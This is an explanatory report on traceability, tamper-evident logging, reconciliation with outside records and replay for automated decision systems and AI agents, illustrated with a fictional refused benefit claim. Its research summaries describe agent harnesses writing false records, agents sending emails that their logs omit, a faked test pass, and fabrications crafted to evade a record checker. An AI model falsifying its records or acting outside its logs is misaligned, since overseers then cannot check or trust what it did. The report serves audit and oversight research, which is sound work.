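# Traceability and testing requirements for automated decision systems: what auditability can and cannot guarantee

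## What it means for an automated decision to be traceable and testable

An *automated decision system* is software that makes, or largely determines, a decision about a person, an object or an action. Some apply fixed rules, and others use a *learned model*, a program whose behaviour comes from patterns in past data. In *Accountable Algorithms*, the computer scientist Joshua Kroll lists financial aid, credit, tax audits and the purging of voter rolls among the decisions that organisations now automate. He notes that the people affected can rarely see the full basis for the result. The algorithm or some of its inputs may be secret, or nobody may have described the process precisely.

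Lawmakers, armed forces and standards bodies have responded by demanding that such systems be traceable and testable. A decision is *traceable* when records link it to its inputs, the version of the system that produced it, the people involved and how those people built the system. A system is *testable* when someone can state what it must do, measure whether it does, and repeat the measurement under the same conditions. Neither property makes a decision correct or fair, but each can provide evidence that helps an outsider find out whether it was.

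### A refused benefit claim

In a fictional case, a public agency pays a benefit to people on low incomes. A learned model uses details of each claim, such as income, household size and earlier claims, to estimate the likelihood that the claimant does not qualify, as a score between 0 and 1. The agency refuses every claim that scores 0.7000 or more. One claimant receives a letter of refusal because the claim scores 0.7001. With a margin of only 0.0001, an out-of-date income figure, a slightly different version of the model or a threshold of 0.7002 could each have turned the refusal into a payment.

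The claimant will want to know which facts the system used and whether they were right, why they led to a refusal, whether a corrected figure would change the result, and where to appeal. Kroll observes that without answers, a person who suspects the process went wrong has little recourse.

A manager at the agency has other questions, such as whether the agency approved this version of the model, and who chose the threshold of 0.7000 and on what evidence. The manager also wants to know how many other claims scored just above the threshold last month, and how many of those claimants did in fact qualify. Finally, the manager needs to know whether a caseworker could have overruled the score, and whether anyone reviewed it.

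A court would ask whether the agency had the power to decide in this way, whether it followed the required procedure, and on what grounds it refused the claim at the time. As Brandes (2026) recounts in *Record Sufficiency*, US courts review an agency's action on the grounds the agency invoked when it acted, and they treat later reasons with suspicion. The agency may elaborate on its original reason but may not supply a new one. An explanation that the benefit agency generates for the hearing is therefore a poor substitute for a record from the day of the refusal.

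Brandes also proposes that a reader who has only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain the decision, bound it, re-derive it (or see why that is impossible) and challenge it. Bounding a decision means knowing what can be inferred from it. The refusal means only that a score reached a threshold, so a second agency that treats it as a finding that the claimant committed fraud has gone beyond the record.

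### Tracing the system and tracing the case

Software engineers used the word *traceability* before policymakers did. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) quotes the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, which defines it roughly as the degree to which one can establish relationships between items such as requirements, system elements and verifications. Engineers traditionally wanted those links to keep software maintainable. *Adapting SQuaRE for Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2019) points out that in AI policy the word has come to mean documentation of how people built a system, and that the motive is responsibility for the system's decisions.

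Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) gives the fullest account of traceability, examining how AI principles and policy documents from around the world use the term. In this account, traceability requires establishing how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose, well enough to explain why it behaves as it does. Records must connect what people built and what the machine did to the goals of governance, in a form people can understand, so an archive is not enough by itself. Kroll also finds gaps between what the principle requires and the tools practitioners have.

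That account covers two kinds of record. *Build traceability* links a system to the data, code, design choices and approvals behind it. For the benefit model, these records would include the past claims used for training, who labelled some of those claims as ineligible, the test results, and the minutes of the meeting where the threshold was approved. *Case traceability* links one decision to what happened in that case: the income figure and its source, the model version, the score, the threshold in force, the time, and any action by a caseworker.

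Thresholds are easy to leave out of a build record because they are neither data nor code. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) makes this point about the thresholds and approval criteria that determine which candidate model an organisation releases. Someone who changes such a threshold can change which model is released without touching the training data. The 0.7000 threshold in the benefit case is a similar policy choice, and even the most detailed record of how the model learned would not show who set it or why.

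An organisation can have one kind of traceability without the other. If the agency bought its model from a supplier, it may have a complete log of the refused claim but know nothing about the training data. If it documented the model thoroughly but kept no logs, it can describe the system but cannot show what happened to this claimant. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) draws the same distinction for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by using other software. Showing what an agent did requires a record of the run, because its configuration can show only what it could do.

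The two kinds are linked by the system's identity, usually a version number, and that link can break. Azarang describes an automated release process that approved a new version of an AI system based on its evaluation evidence. In all fourteen evidence records, the field that should have identified the evaluated system was empty. The one remaining identifier was the same for two different releases, so nobody could tell from the evidence which system it described. The cause was a wiring error that took less than a week to repair. An outside tool found the gap, which shows that a release process can have checks at every gate and still miss one. A single case doesn't show how often such gaps occur.

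Inputs raise a similar difficulty because they often come from elsewhere. The benefit agency may take its income figures from a tax authority, which takes them from employers. Researchers call tracing these flows *decision provenance*. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) reports its proponents' view that accountability depends on following data across technical and organisational boundaries, and that inspecting the model alone is too narrow.

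In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) propose a way to decide what to record, called *reviewability*. They treat automated decision-making as a process with both human and technical parts, and divide it into four stages: commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation. At each stage, the organisation works out which records a reviewer would need and records what actually happens, which may differ from what the design documents predict. For the benefit system, the commissioning records would include the reasons for automating refusals, which a log of scores would not contain.

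Reviewability also limits how much information should be provided. The information should be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the person who needs it. A claimant who receives several million model parameters has learned less than one who receives the income figure the agency used. But the framework does not specify what a record should look like, so two agencies could follow it faithfully and produce records that no one can compare. Brandes addresses this gap for the record of a single decision.

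### Six terms and how they come apart

Writers use traceability and related terms in conflicting ways. *FUTURE-AI* (2021), a set of recommendations for medical imaging, notes that the European Commission's expert group on AI made traceability one component of transparency, alongside explainability and open communication about a system's limitations. The *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022) places traceability under accountability. The definitions below stay close to those in *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) and *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026).

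| Term | Meaning | In the benefit case |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Records link a decision to its inputs, the system version, the people involved and the way they built the system | Traceable but not transparent: the agency keeps every link and shows the claimant none of them |
| Transparency | Information about the system's design, data and use is available to the people concerned | Transparent but not explainable: the agency publishes the code and the model, and no reader can work out what pushed the score to 0.7001 |
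| Explainability | People can understand how the system reached its output | Explainable but not auditable: the letter names irregular income as the main factor, but the agency has deleted the inputs, so nobody can check |
| Auditability | The system produces, keeps and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for an audit to reach a verdict | Auditable but not audited: the evidence sits in an archive that nobody examines |
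| Auditing | Someone who did not make the system or its records checks them systematically against stated criteria | Audited but not accountable: the auditor finds an out-of-date income figure, and no one has the power to reverse the refusal or call an official to answer |
| Accountability | An authority can determine compliance and make someone answer for the decision | A tribunal can order payment and require the agency to account for the error |

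An organisation does not have to satisfy the rows in order. A regulator with confidential access can audit a system that is closed to the public, and Verma and colleagues stress that auditability does not depend on a model being transparent or explainable, although both help. Published code is particularly weak evidence that a system satisfies the other rows. In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) argues that disclosing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a system. It is more important to know how its makers chose the requirements, which alternatives they rejected and why they judged the system fit for use. Kroll says this information almost always exists, but the people who need it for a review often cannot get it.

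Nian and colleagues hold that no AI agent system can be accountable without auditability. They use "accountability" to mean the ability to determine compliance and assign responsibility, which makes the claim close to true by definition, since an investigator can do neither without evidence. But auditability does not guarantee accountability, as Kroll's *Fallacy of Inscrutability* also observes, because authorities may not act on the evidence they have.

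Responsibility can also be divided among so many people that no one is held responsible. *Accountability in Computer Systems* (Kroll, 2020) discusses the first Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself after launch on 4 June 1996. Investigators traced the loss to software that tried to fit too large a number into a 16-bit format. Programmers, designers, test engineers and managers could each have caught the fault, but no individual or part of the development team was held directly responsible. The European Space Agency did answer for the failure as an organisation. Whether this was a failure of accountability therefore depends on who was supposed to answer, and to whom.

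### What makes a requirement testable

A testable requirement states what is required, with an outcome that someone can measure and conditions that another tester can reproduce. The claim "the benefit system is fair" does not yet meet this standard. Zhao makes the same point about the claim "our agent is safe", which fails before an auditor examines any records because it names no policy, scope, evidence or rule for reaching a verdict.

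The agency might require version 3.2 of the model, with a threshold of 0.7000, to refuse no more than 2% of the claimants whom caseworkers found eligible in the 10,000 claims they decided last year. The outcome is a rate, and the conditions are the set of claims, the version, the threshold and any settings that affect the score. If the requirement omits the version, a second tester who gets 4% cannot tell whether the first result was wrong or the model has changed.

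If 8,000 of those claimants were eligible, the system could wrongly refuse as many as 160 of them and still pass. A pass supports a claim about the decisions as a whole, but it doesn't show whether the claimant at 0.7001 resembles one of the 160. The case record may reveal the wrong income figure in one file, but it doesn't show the error rate. The manager therefore needs a test to answer the question about claims just above the line, and the claimant needs a trace to answer the question about the income figure.

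A system can also pass a test of the wrong thing. Kroll's *Accountability in Computer Systems* distinguishes between whether a system follows the rules people set for it and whether those rules are right. Engineers call checking the first *verification* and checking the second *validation*. The 2% requirement assumes the caseworkers' decisions were correct. If caseworkers wrongly turned away people with irregular incomes, a model that copies them will score well, and more testing against the same decisions will not expose the mistake.

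Traceability and testability support each other during development. Engineers following NASA's software engineering handbook trace each requirement to the test cases that verify it, which exposes untested requirements. When a test fails, they trace the failure back to the requirement to see what needs correcting.

### Where the demand came from

Financial audit supplied the basic method, in which an independent practitioner checks a statement against suitable criteria using obtainable evidence. Safety engineering added the practice of linking requirements, designs and tests. Accidents such as the loss of Ariane 5 led software engineers to spend decades reflecting on what makes critical systems reliable.

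The use of algorithms in the public sector then extended the concern to the people affected by their decisions. The news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, and found that Black arrestees wrongly received high-risk ratings nearly twice as often as white arrestees. According to *From Principles to Practice* (2024), the US Government Accountability Office had included traceability in its AI framework by 2021, with advice to document the results of monitoring and any corrective action. The Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory body, had already approved "traceable" as one of five principles in October 2019, Inside Defense reported. The EU AI Act has since made automatic logging a legal requirement for high-risk systems.

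These traditions have left organisations with several kinds of evidence, which are not interchangeable. Zhao's analysis suggests pairing each claim with the records that would settle it and with what those records cannot show. Suppose an organisation claims that a person approves every external message an agent sends. The right authorisation records can show that someone approved each message beforehand, but not what that person understood. The benefit agency might hold a log entry, a second run of the model, a generated explanation, a test report and an auditor's opinion. It would need to work out which claims about the refusal, or about the system behind it, each of these can settle.

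## What a log can settle, and what it cannot

A log is a time-ordered record of events that software writes while it runs. For each claim, the benefit agency's log might hold entries for the income figure the system fetched, the score, the refusal and the letter. An auditor needs to know whether the entries are detailed enough, whether anyone has changed them, and whether any are missing. A safeguard against one of these problems may not prevent the others.

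### What the entries must contain

Nian and colleagues start from the verdict an auditor wants to reach about an action, which they write as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action, c its context, ν the finding that it complied with or violated a policy, r the person or component responsible, and σ the guarantee that protects the record from alteration. Each part depends on a different property of the log, which gives five dimensions of auditability.

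*Action recoverability* is the degree to which an auditor can reconstruct what the system did. It has two measures, one for whether actions appear in the log and one for whether their details do. If the agency's log has an entry for every refusal, its coverage is complete, but if each entry reads only "claim refused", the auditor can recover almost nothing. *Lifecycle coverage* concerns the phases around an action, such as retries and approvals. The system might have scored the claim at 0.6990, lost its connection to the tax authority, and scored the claim again at 0.7001. If the log holds only the last score, the auditor can't tell from it that there was a retry.

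*Policy checkability* means that the log entries are enough to decide mechanically whether the system followed a stated rule. *Responsibility attribution* means that an auditor can trace an action from the component that carried it out back to the person who initiated it. *Evidence integrity* is how well the log is protected against later changes, ranging from no protection to append-only storage to hash chains and digital signatures.

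Any of the five can fail while the other four hold. Nian and colleagues argue informally that no sixth is needed, and they give no guidance on how strict a standard an organisation should set for each.

The main formal result concerns policy checkability, meaning whether a log contains enough information to determine if a policy was followed. Suppose the agency has a rule that a caseworker must review every refusal with a score below 0.7100 before the letter goes out. The log records the claim number, score, threshold, model version and time, but has no field for a reviewer. Nobody can tell from this log whether the agency followed the rule, and more entries with the same fields would not help.

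In general, let π be a rule, F(π) the set of fields needed to decide it, S(π) the steps whose entries could bear on it, and R(s) the fields that the log L preserves about step s. As long as S(π) contains at least one step:

if there is a field f ∈ F(π) such that f ∉ R(s) for every s ∈ S(π), then π(L) = ⊥.

The symbol ⊥ means that the rule is undecidable from the record. The proof is that a decision requires every field in F(π) to appear somewhere in the relevant entries, and f appears in none of them.

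This is close to true by definition, because the framework treats a rule as decidable only when every field on its list is available. An auditor can detect some violations with fewer fields. Suppose the rule also required the reviewer to be a senior caseworker, and the log showed the time of the review but not the reviewer's grade. A review dated after the letter would still break the rule. The practical warning holds, though, because whoever designs the log's format decides in advance which rules an auditor can confirm. Zhao found this kind of gap in a draft internet standard for AI agents, whose minimum audit fields include the requested action but not details such as an email's recipient.

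### When a field is present but holds no answer

Including a field in a log does not ensure that anyone fills it with useful information. Brandes calls a record *sufficient* when it is true and gives readers all they need for tasks ranging from explaining the decision to challenging it. Software can check only a small part of what makes a record sufficient.

Brandes separates four easily confused properties. *Conformance* means that the required fields are filled in and consistent with one another, which software can check. *Adequacy* means that the answers are specific enough to use, which a reader has to judge. *Fidelity* means that the record is true, which requires outside evidence to establish. The *merits* concern whether the decision was right. A sufficient record needs adequacy and fidelity, but the decision it describes can still be wrong.

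To illustrate the limits of automatic checks, Brandes made 164 altered copies of three invented records, each with one defect. Validation against the record format caught all 51 copies with a missing top-level property but none of the other 113, which had blank answers, missing specialist fields or contradictions. Brandes designed both the defects and the format, so these proportions are not estimates for real records. Separately, Brandes rewrote one record so that a dissenting vote appeared as agreement, and the false record passed every check, including three stricter ones designed for the study.

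Real records have similar weaknesses. Online platforms in the EU submit statements of reasons to a public database when they restrict content. Brandes examined one statement from each of 25 platforms, using a language model to grade them and then checking its grades. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the content fell under the rule. One platform had filled the required field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty".

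### From one decision to a claim about many

Organisations usually make claims about all their decisions, such as "a caseworker reviews every marginal refusal". Zhao's method fixes four things before anyone looks at the records: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records required and who writes each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict. Fixing the rule first prevents either side from choosing one that suits the evidence.

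The verdict is *contradicted* if the records show that any action within the claim's scope violated the policy. It is *supported* only if the evidence shows that the records captured every such action and that each one complied. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record.

Zhao works through a teaching example with made-up records; no agent was run. A firm has an AI agent that summarises documents and emails them, and the firm states that "a person approves every external email". Zhao rewrites this as the claim that every external email the agent sent with an attachment in March 2026 complied with version 3 of a policy called P-7. P-7 requires a signed-in person to approve a *grant*, a permission that names the recipient and identifies the attachment, before the email is sent. The rewritten claim is narrower than the firm's statement because it leaves out emails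 without attachments and lets one approval cover a batch. The agent, the server that issues grants, and the mail gateway that every external email must pass through each keep a separate log.

In State A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It shows that the agent can email any address and that someone set up an approval step. It contains no record of any email, so the auditor can't determine whether the claim about March is true.

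State B adds the three logs for one email. The server recorded a user's approval at 10:02:11, the agent logged the sending at 10:02:14, and the gateway logged the delivery a second later. All three logs show the same recipient and attachment. This email complied with P-7, but the auditor would have to match every other delivery in March to support the claim.

The email in State C went to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation that a user gave in its chat window, but the server's log contains no grant. A confirmation in the agent's interface does not satisfy P-7, whatever the user intended, so this email violated the policy and contradicts the claim about the whole month. This finding holds only if the server's log is complete for the period in which someone could have issued the grant.

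In state D, the log is incomplete. The agent's entry for another email lists no grant and lacks the identifier that would link it to other records, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. The remaining records don't show whether a grant existed, so the verdict for this email is undecidable. An auditor who reported a violation would be wrongly treating missing records as evidence that there was no grant. The auditor should also report the lost log as a separate failing.

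In State E, the agent's log is signed and passes its integrity check, but it lists three emails where the gateway's log lists four. The fourth email also has no matching grant. The agent may have sent it by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have sent it from the same account. Until another record shows who sent it, the verdict on this email is undecidable.

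The claim about March fails because of the single email in State C. Even without that email, the firm would have to account for every delivery before calling the claim supported. One entry can therefore refute a claim like this, but supporting it requires evidence that the log is complete.

### Hash chains, signatures and checkpoints

The signed log in State E passed its check because such checks detect changes to entries, and they work in a specific way. A *hash function* turns any text into a short code. Changing one character of the text changes the code, and finding a second text with the same code is meant to be infeasible. In a *hash chain*, the code for each entry also depends on the code before it. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, gives the formula, in which ‖ means joining two pieces of text and SHA-256 is a widely used hash function:

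hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

The chain below covers the refused benefit claim. Its four-character codes are invented, as a real SHA-256 code has 64 characters.

| Entry | Content (eᵢ) | Previous code (hᵢ₋₁) | New code (hᵢ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00:01, income 14,200 | 0000 | a41c |
| 2 | 09:00:02, score 0.7001 | a41c | 7be9 |
| 3 | 09:00:03, claim refused | 7be9 | 30d2 |

Suppose an official changes the score in entry 2 to 0.7301 so that the refusal looks less marginal. An auditor then recomputes the codes from the top. Entry 1 still gives a41c, but a41c joined to the altered entry 2 gives c58f instead of 7be9, so the auditor knows something changed there. Deleting entry 2 is also detectable, because entry 3's code depends on 7be9 and the entry now before it has the code a41c. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) provides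 a small open-source program that performs this check and reports the position of the first mismatch.

A more careful official could replace 7be9 with c58f and then recompute the code for entry 3. The altered chain would be consistent, because computing a hash requires no secret. *Digital signatures* make this harder. The agency signs each entry with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder without the private key can't produce valid signatures for altered entries, but the agency can, since it holds the key.

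The log is protected against rewriting by the agency only if someone else holds a *checkpoint*. If an ombudsman had received the latest code, 30d2, and the number of entries, 3, the ombudsman would notice that the rewritten chain ended in a different code.

A checkpoint also exposes the deletion of the newest entries, which chains and signatures miss. If the official deletes entry 3, the last in the log, the first two entries and their signatures remain valid, and the log only looks shorter. Shaw points out that a chain that has lost its newest entries still verifies, so Ojewale and colleagues go too far when they write that replaying the chain can confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the trail.

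| Attack | Hash chain alone | Chain with signatures | Chain with an outside checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit or delete a middle entry and leave the later codes alone | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Edit or delete a middle entry and recompute the later codes | Missed | Caught, unless the attacker has the key | Caught, if the entry is older than the checkpoint |
| Cut off the newest entries | Missed | Missed | Caught, if the entries are older than the checkpoint |
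| Never write the event down | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Between checkpoints, the log's owner can still rewrite or remove entries. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a logging system that groups entries into signed, linked batches. Without an outside witness, even this design can't expose an operator who restores an older valid copy, shows different versions to different people, or drops entries before sealing a batch.

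Nian and colleagues give signed records the highest level on their integrity scale, whether or not another party holds a checkpoint. A log at that level could therefore still have been rewritten and signed again by its owner. They do note that signing a log late cannot show that it was unaltered beforehand.

### Events that nobody wrote down

The result is the same across the last row of the table because every code and signature is computed from entries that exist. Zhao proves this by comparing two possible histories. In one, an agent sends two approved emails and logs both. In the other, it also sends an unapproved email and leaves it out of the log. The two logs are identical, so any method that reads only the agent's log must give the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be false in the second history and "contradicted" would be false in the first, which leaves only "undecidable".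 Signing the log or depositing checkpoints of it makes no difference, because the signatures and checkpoints can also be identical.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a hash chain can verify even when the records in it are false. The experiment used a *harness*, the software that runs an AI agent, calls tools for it and records what it does. Dai, Yang and colleagues gave one harness a hash chain and then made it write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out the AI model's reply, in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced, and the chain verified in all 28.

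The researchers also found unplanned omissions. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and asked for a single call, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this and one other reason, 19 of 28 unmodified runs produced records with missing calls, and nothing in those records showed that calls were missing. The researchers then had a language model review the source code of 16 agent frameworks. It found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself. A second model agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and gave partial credit on the other.

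Crashes can also cause gaps, because a system may announce a decision before saving the record to disk. If it crashes in between, the decision stands but the record is lost. Shaw tested this on a service that allows or denies the actions of AI agents. With the database set to confirm entries before saving them to disk, five runs with crashes lost the records of seven decisions that users had already received, yet every chain still passed verification.

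In its normal design, the service gives a decision only after the log entry has reached the disk. Shaw tested this design in 70 runs with 13 kinds of fault, such as crashes, network failures and full storage. Across 155,946 requests, every decision that reached a user was in the log. But the log also contained 287 decisions for requests that never received an answer, and another 4,548 that arrived after the user's software had stopped waiting, so an entry that reads "allowed" doesn't prove that the action took place. Shaw ran all the tests on one laptop and did not test a loss of power.

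### Checking against a record the system does not write

To find missing events, an auditor needs a second record from a source the system does not control. The auditor compares the two records in both directions, which accountants call *reconciliation*. The system failed to log any event that appears only in the outside record, and an event that appears only in the system's log may never have happened. If the benefit agency's log shows 412 refusals for a week and its mail contractor lists 415 refusal letters, at least three refusals have no log entry.

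Dai and colleagues tested this with a ledger kept outside the harness. It recorded every message between the harness and the model, the programs the harness started, and the files it changed. The researchers fixed their comparison rules before collecting records from 84 runs, then altered copies of some of those records. Comparing the records with the ledger caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 originals. Among the AI models given the records without the ledger, the best one, judged partly by how few false alarms it raised, detected only about half of the alterations in a comparable set.

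The researchers also gave a model the rules and asked it to insert fabrications that the comparison would miss. All 65 attempts that used new text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the record succeeded, because the rules checked only whether each sentence had occurred, not how many times. A one-line change fixed this, and every attempt in the next round failed.

Where the second record is made also matters. In another experiment, the harness changed a failed software test into a pass before showing the result to the model. The false result appeared in both the harness's record and the ledger's copy of the messages. But the ledger had separately recorded the test program's exit code, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where it occurred.

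Whoever writes the second record must also be independent. The operator of the ledger could alter it, so Dai and colleagues compared it with the AI provider's own stored copies of 708 model calls, and all of them matched. The comparison also covers only events that reach the point where the second record is made. The benefit agency's mail contractor, for example, would have no record of a refusal that officials gave by telephone.

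Where no complete outside record exists, statistics can sometimes estimate how much is missing. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking and releasing one catch, then counting how many animals in a second catch have marks. The same method works with two incomplete logs. If one log has 80 actions, another has 60, and 48 appear in both, the simplest estimate of the total is 80 × 60 ÷ 48 = 100. The logs contain 92 different actions between them, so about 8 are in neither. The calculation assumes that an action missing from one log is no more likely than others to be missing from the other.

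*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applied a version of this method to AI agents whose logs were losing entries. When the researchers also had a record of the system's final state, the estimated range contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. With only the two activity logs, it did so in 10 of those runs. The researchers had excluded 23 of the 300 planned runs, and if those counted as failures, the results would not meet their own standard for showing that the method is reliable. Even a good estimate gives only a total, and a claimant whose refusal was not logged needs the missing entry itself.

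### How close current systems come

Nian and colleagues offer three sets of evidence on how auditable AI agents are today and how much more auditable they could be. All three rely on tools the group built.

A program that scans source code for security weaknesses reported 617 findings, 269 of them critical, in six well-known open-source agent projects. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from a language model without checking it. The scan did not measure whether anyone could audit the projects. The researchers argue that a system with such weaknesses is unlikely to produce trustworthy records, which is plausible but indirect.

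To see whether better records are practical, the group tested a program that intercepts each action before an agent carries it out, checks it against a policy, and writes a signed, hash-chained record. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless actions. Over 1,000 consecutive interceptions, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, which is short compared with the seconds a language model can take to respond. The group's list of what makes up that delay does not include waiting for the record to reach the disk, so the figure may not reflect the time needed to write a record that survives a crash. When one agent delegated work to another, the program captured only part of the chain of responsibility.

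The third set of experiments tested what an auditor could recover without the logs. While several agents wrote a joint text, the researchers steered each agent's word choices towards a slight statistical pattern that someone with the right key could detect. With four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the text's tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. In a harder test with all agent identifiers removed, it attributed 21.5% to 24.5% correctly, against at most 4.2% for other methods. The method helps only organisations that planted the patterns beforehand. It can suggest which agent wrote a passage, but not whether anyone approved it, and the researchers say it can't check policies or repair altered records.

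They have not yet combined these parts to audit one working system from start to finish. The results suggest that good records are technically feasible, but don't show how often organisations keep them.

### The costs of keeping records

Waiting for each entry to reach the disk slows a system down. In Beshane's tests, a system that did not wait handled about 27,200 requests a second with a median delay of 0.14 milliseconds. Waiting cut the rate to about 242 a second, with a delay of 16 milliseconds. In Shaw's service, writing the entry took about 45% of the server's time for each decision, and one customer's chain could sustain about 58 decisions a second. At that rate the benefit agency could process 10,000 claims in under three minutes, so it has no need to skip the wait for the sake of speed. An online advertising exchange might choose to skip it.

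Keeping a second record to check the first takes extra storage. The ledger that Dai and colleagues used needed at least 1.08 times as much storage as the records it checked. The form they kept, which included every rewritten version of some files, needed 2.78 times as much.

Privacy is harder to deal with. A detailed log of benefit claims creates a second copy of people's incomes and family circumstances that could be stolen. An agent's log may also contain passwords or access keys that the agent passed to other software. If a log uses a hash chain, deleting an entry when its retention period ends breaks the chain.

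One remedy is to keep personal data out of the chain. Ojewale and colleagues propose logging hashes and redacted summaries that point to fuller records under stricter access controls. Organisations that can't share their records with one another could exchange signed references to them. Beshane's system stores hashes of users' requests instead of the text. If the agency did this with the income figure, it could delete the figure later without breaking the chain. If the tax authority still has a copy, anyone could hash it and confirm that it was the figure the system used. If no copy survives, the hash can't restore the figure, and a claimant who appeals after the deletion has nothing to check.

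Hashing also fails to protect values that are easy to guess, as Beshane warns. If incomes are whole numbers from 0 to 50,000, an intruder can hash all 50,001 possibilities in moments and see which hash matches. Encryption avoids this problem. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system that encrypts the contents of entries by default and lets the operator disclose them one event at a time. Its designers state that completeness is not a goal, so the system protects the events it receives but does not guarantee that it receives them all.

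Keeping less data reduces these risks, but every field the agency leaves out may make some rule undecidable. For second records, Zhao suggests keeping only the fields that the decision rule needs and limiting access and retention. The agency then has to work out, before it designs the log, which rules an auditor will want to check, and it won't foresee every dispute. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the conflict with data protection law and say they have not established which privacy measures preserve enough detail for an audit.

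Detailed records also expose the people who write them. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues adjusting or falsifying records, in one case changing them in bulk before an audit and changing them back afterwards.

### A faultless log of a wrong decision

Even a complete and truthful log may describe a mistake. Brandes constructed a record of a system applying a rule that flags a change to a clinical trial's main outcome as important if researchers made the change after they began enrolling patients. The record truthfully lists an enrollment start date later than the change, shows that the system did not compare the two dates, and gives the result as "important". The record still serves its purpose, because a reader who was not present can apply the rule to the listed dates and find the error.

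Other errors leave no such contradiction. *From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scores requests to an AI model for signs of a *jailbreak*, an attempt to get round the model's safety rules. If the scoring model gives a real jailbreak a score of 0.05, the system correctly treats the score as low and lets the request through. The log accurately records the score, the threshold and the result. Chen and colleagues note that this record shows that the decision followed from the score, but not that the score was accurate.

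The refused benefit claim could be an error of this kind. The log shows an income of 14,200, a score of 0.7001, a threshold of 0.7000 and a refusal. The entries are signed, the ombudsman holds a matching checkpoint, and the mail contractor's list includes the letter. The tax authority did supply that income figure, but it was last year's income, and the employer has since cut the claimant's hours. The evidence of the mistake is on a payslip that the agency's system never received.

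## Whether a past decision can be reproduced and the system behind it verified

A tribunal hearing the claimant's appeal might ask the agency to run the claim again, which is called *replay*. If the same version of the model, given the logged income of 14,200, returns 0.7001, the result matches the log. Replay can expose a log entry that the model could not have produced, and it lets the tribunal check whether the refusal would stand with a corrected income. Both uses work only if the agency has kept everything that affected the score and the computer gives the same result from the same materials.

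### What replay needs

| Item | What the agency must keep | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The file of numbers that the model learned | The supplier overwrites version 3.2 |
| Code | The scoring program and the software libraries it uses | A library update changes how the program treats a missing household size |
| Configuration | The threshold, rounding rule and other settings | With rounding to three decimals, a score of 0.6996 becomes a refusal |
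| Random seeds | The number from which the program derives its random choices | A second run makes different choices |
| Retrieved documents | Any text the system looked up, as it stood that day | The agency has since amended its guidance |
| Tool results | Replies from other software, such as the tax authority's | The authority has since corrected the income |
| Hardware behaviour | The type and number of processors, and the order of the arithmetic | The same sum gives a slightly different total |

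*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) describes a system with no recorded seed, the US State Department's Diversity Visa Lottery, which ranks applicants in random order to award 50,000 visas a year. Its software appeared to take random numbers from the computer's operating system, so a second run would produce different winners and nobody could check the first list.

One proposal is to compute every random choice from one short recorded number, the *seed*. The procedure must also prevent the operator from trying different seeds until a favoured applicant wins. A safeguard is to derive the seed from both a number the operator fixed in advance and numbers from outside sources, such as a public draw or the applicants.

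### Why the same inputs can give a different score

Computers store most fractions in *floating-point* form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Rounding happens after each addition, so the total can depend on the order. Suppose the benefit model adds 0.6004 for irregular income and 0.5000 for earlier claims, and subtracts 0.4003 for household size. On a machine that keeps four significant digits, two orders give two decisions:

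(0.6004 + 0.5000) − 0.4003 = 1.100 − 0.4003 = 0.6997, so the agency pays.

(0.6004 − 0.4003) + 0.5000 = 0.2001 + 0.5000 = 0.7001, so the agency refuses.

The exact subtotal in the upper line is 1.1004, which needs five digits, and the machine drops the last one.

A small scoring model would normally use a format with about 16 significant digits, and reordering its sums would rarely move a score by 0.0001. Large language models often use a 16-bit format, bfloat16, that keeps only two or three significant digits. It has no value between about 0.6992 and 0.7031, so it can't represent 0.7001.

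Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) showed that in language models the changing order comes mainly from *batching*. A server processes several users' requests together, and its arithmetic routines, called *kernels*, split up their sums differently for different batch sizes. One user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. Engineers had often blamed the processor's many cores, which may finish their work in a different sequence each time, but repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU) gave exactly the same result every time.

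To measure the effect, the company sent the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. It set the temperature to 0, which makes the model choose the most probable next token every time. The model still produced 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

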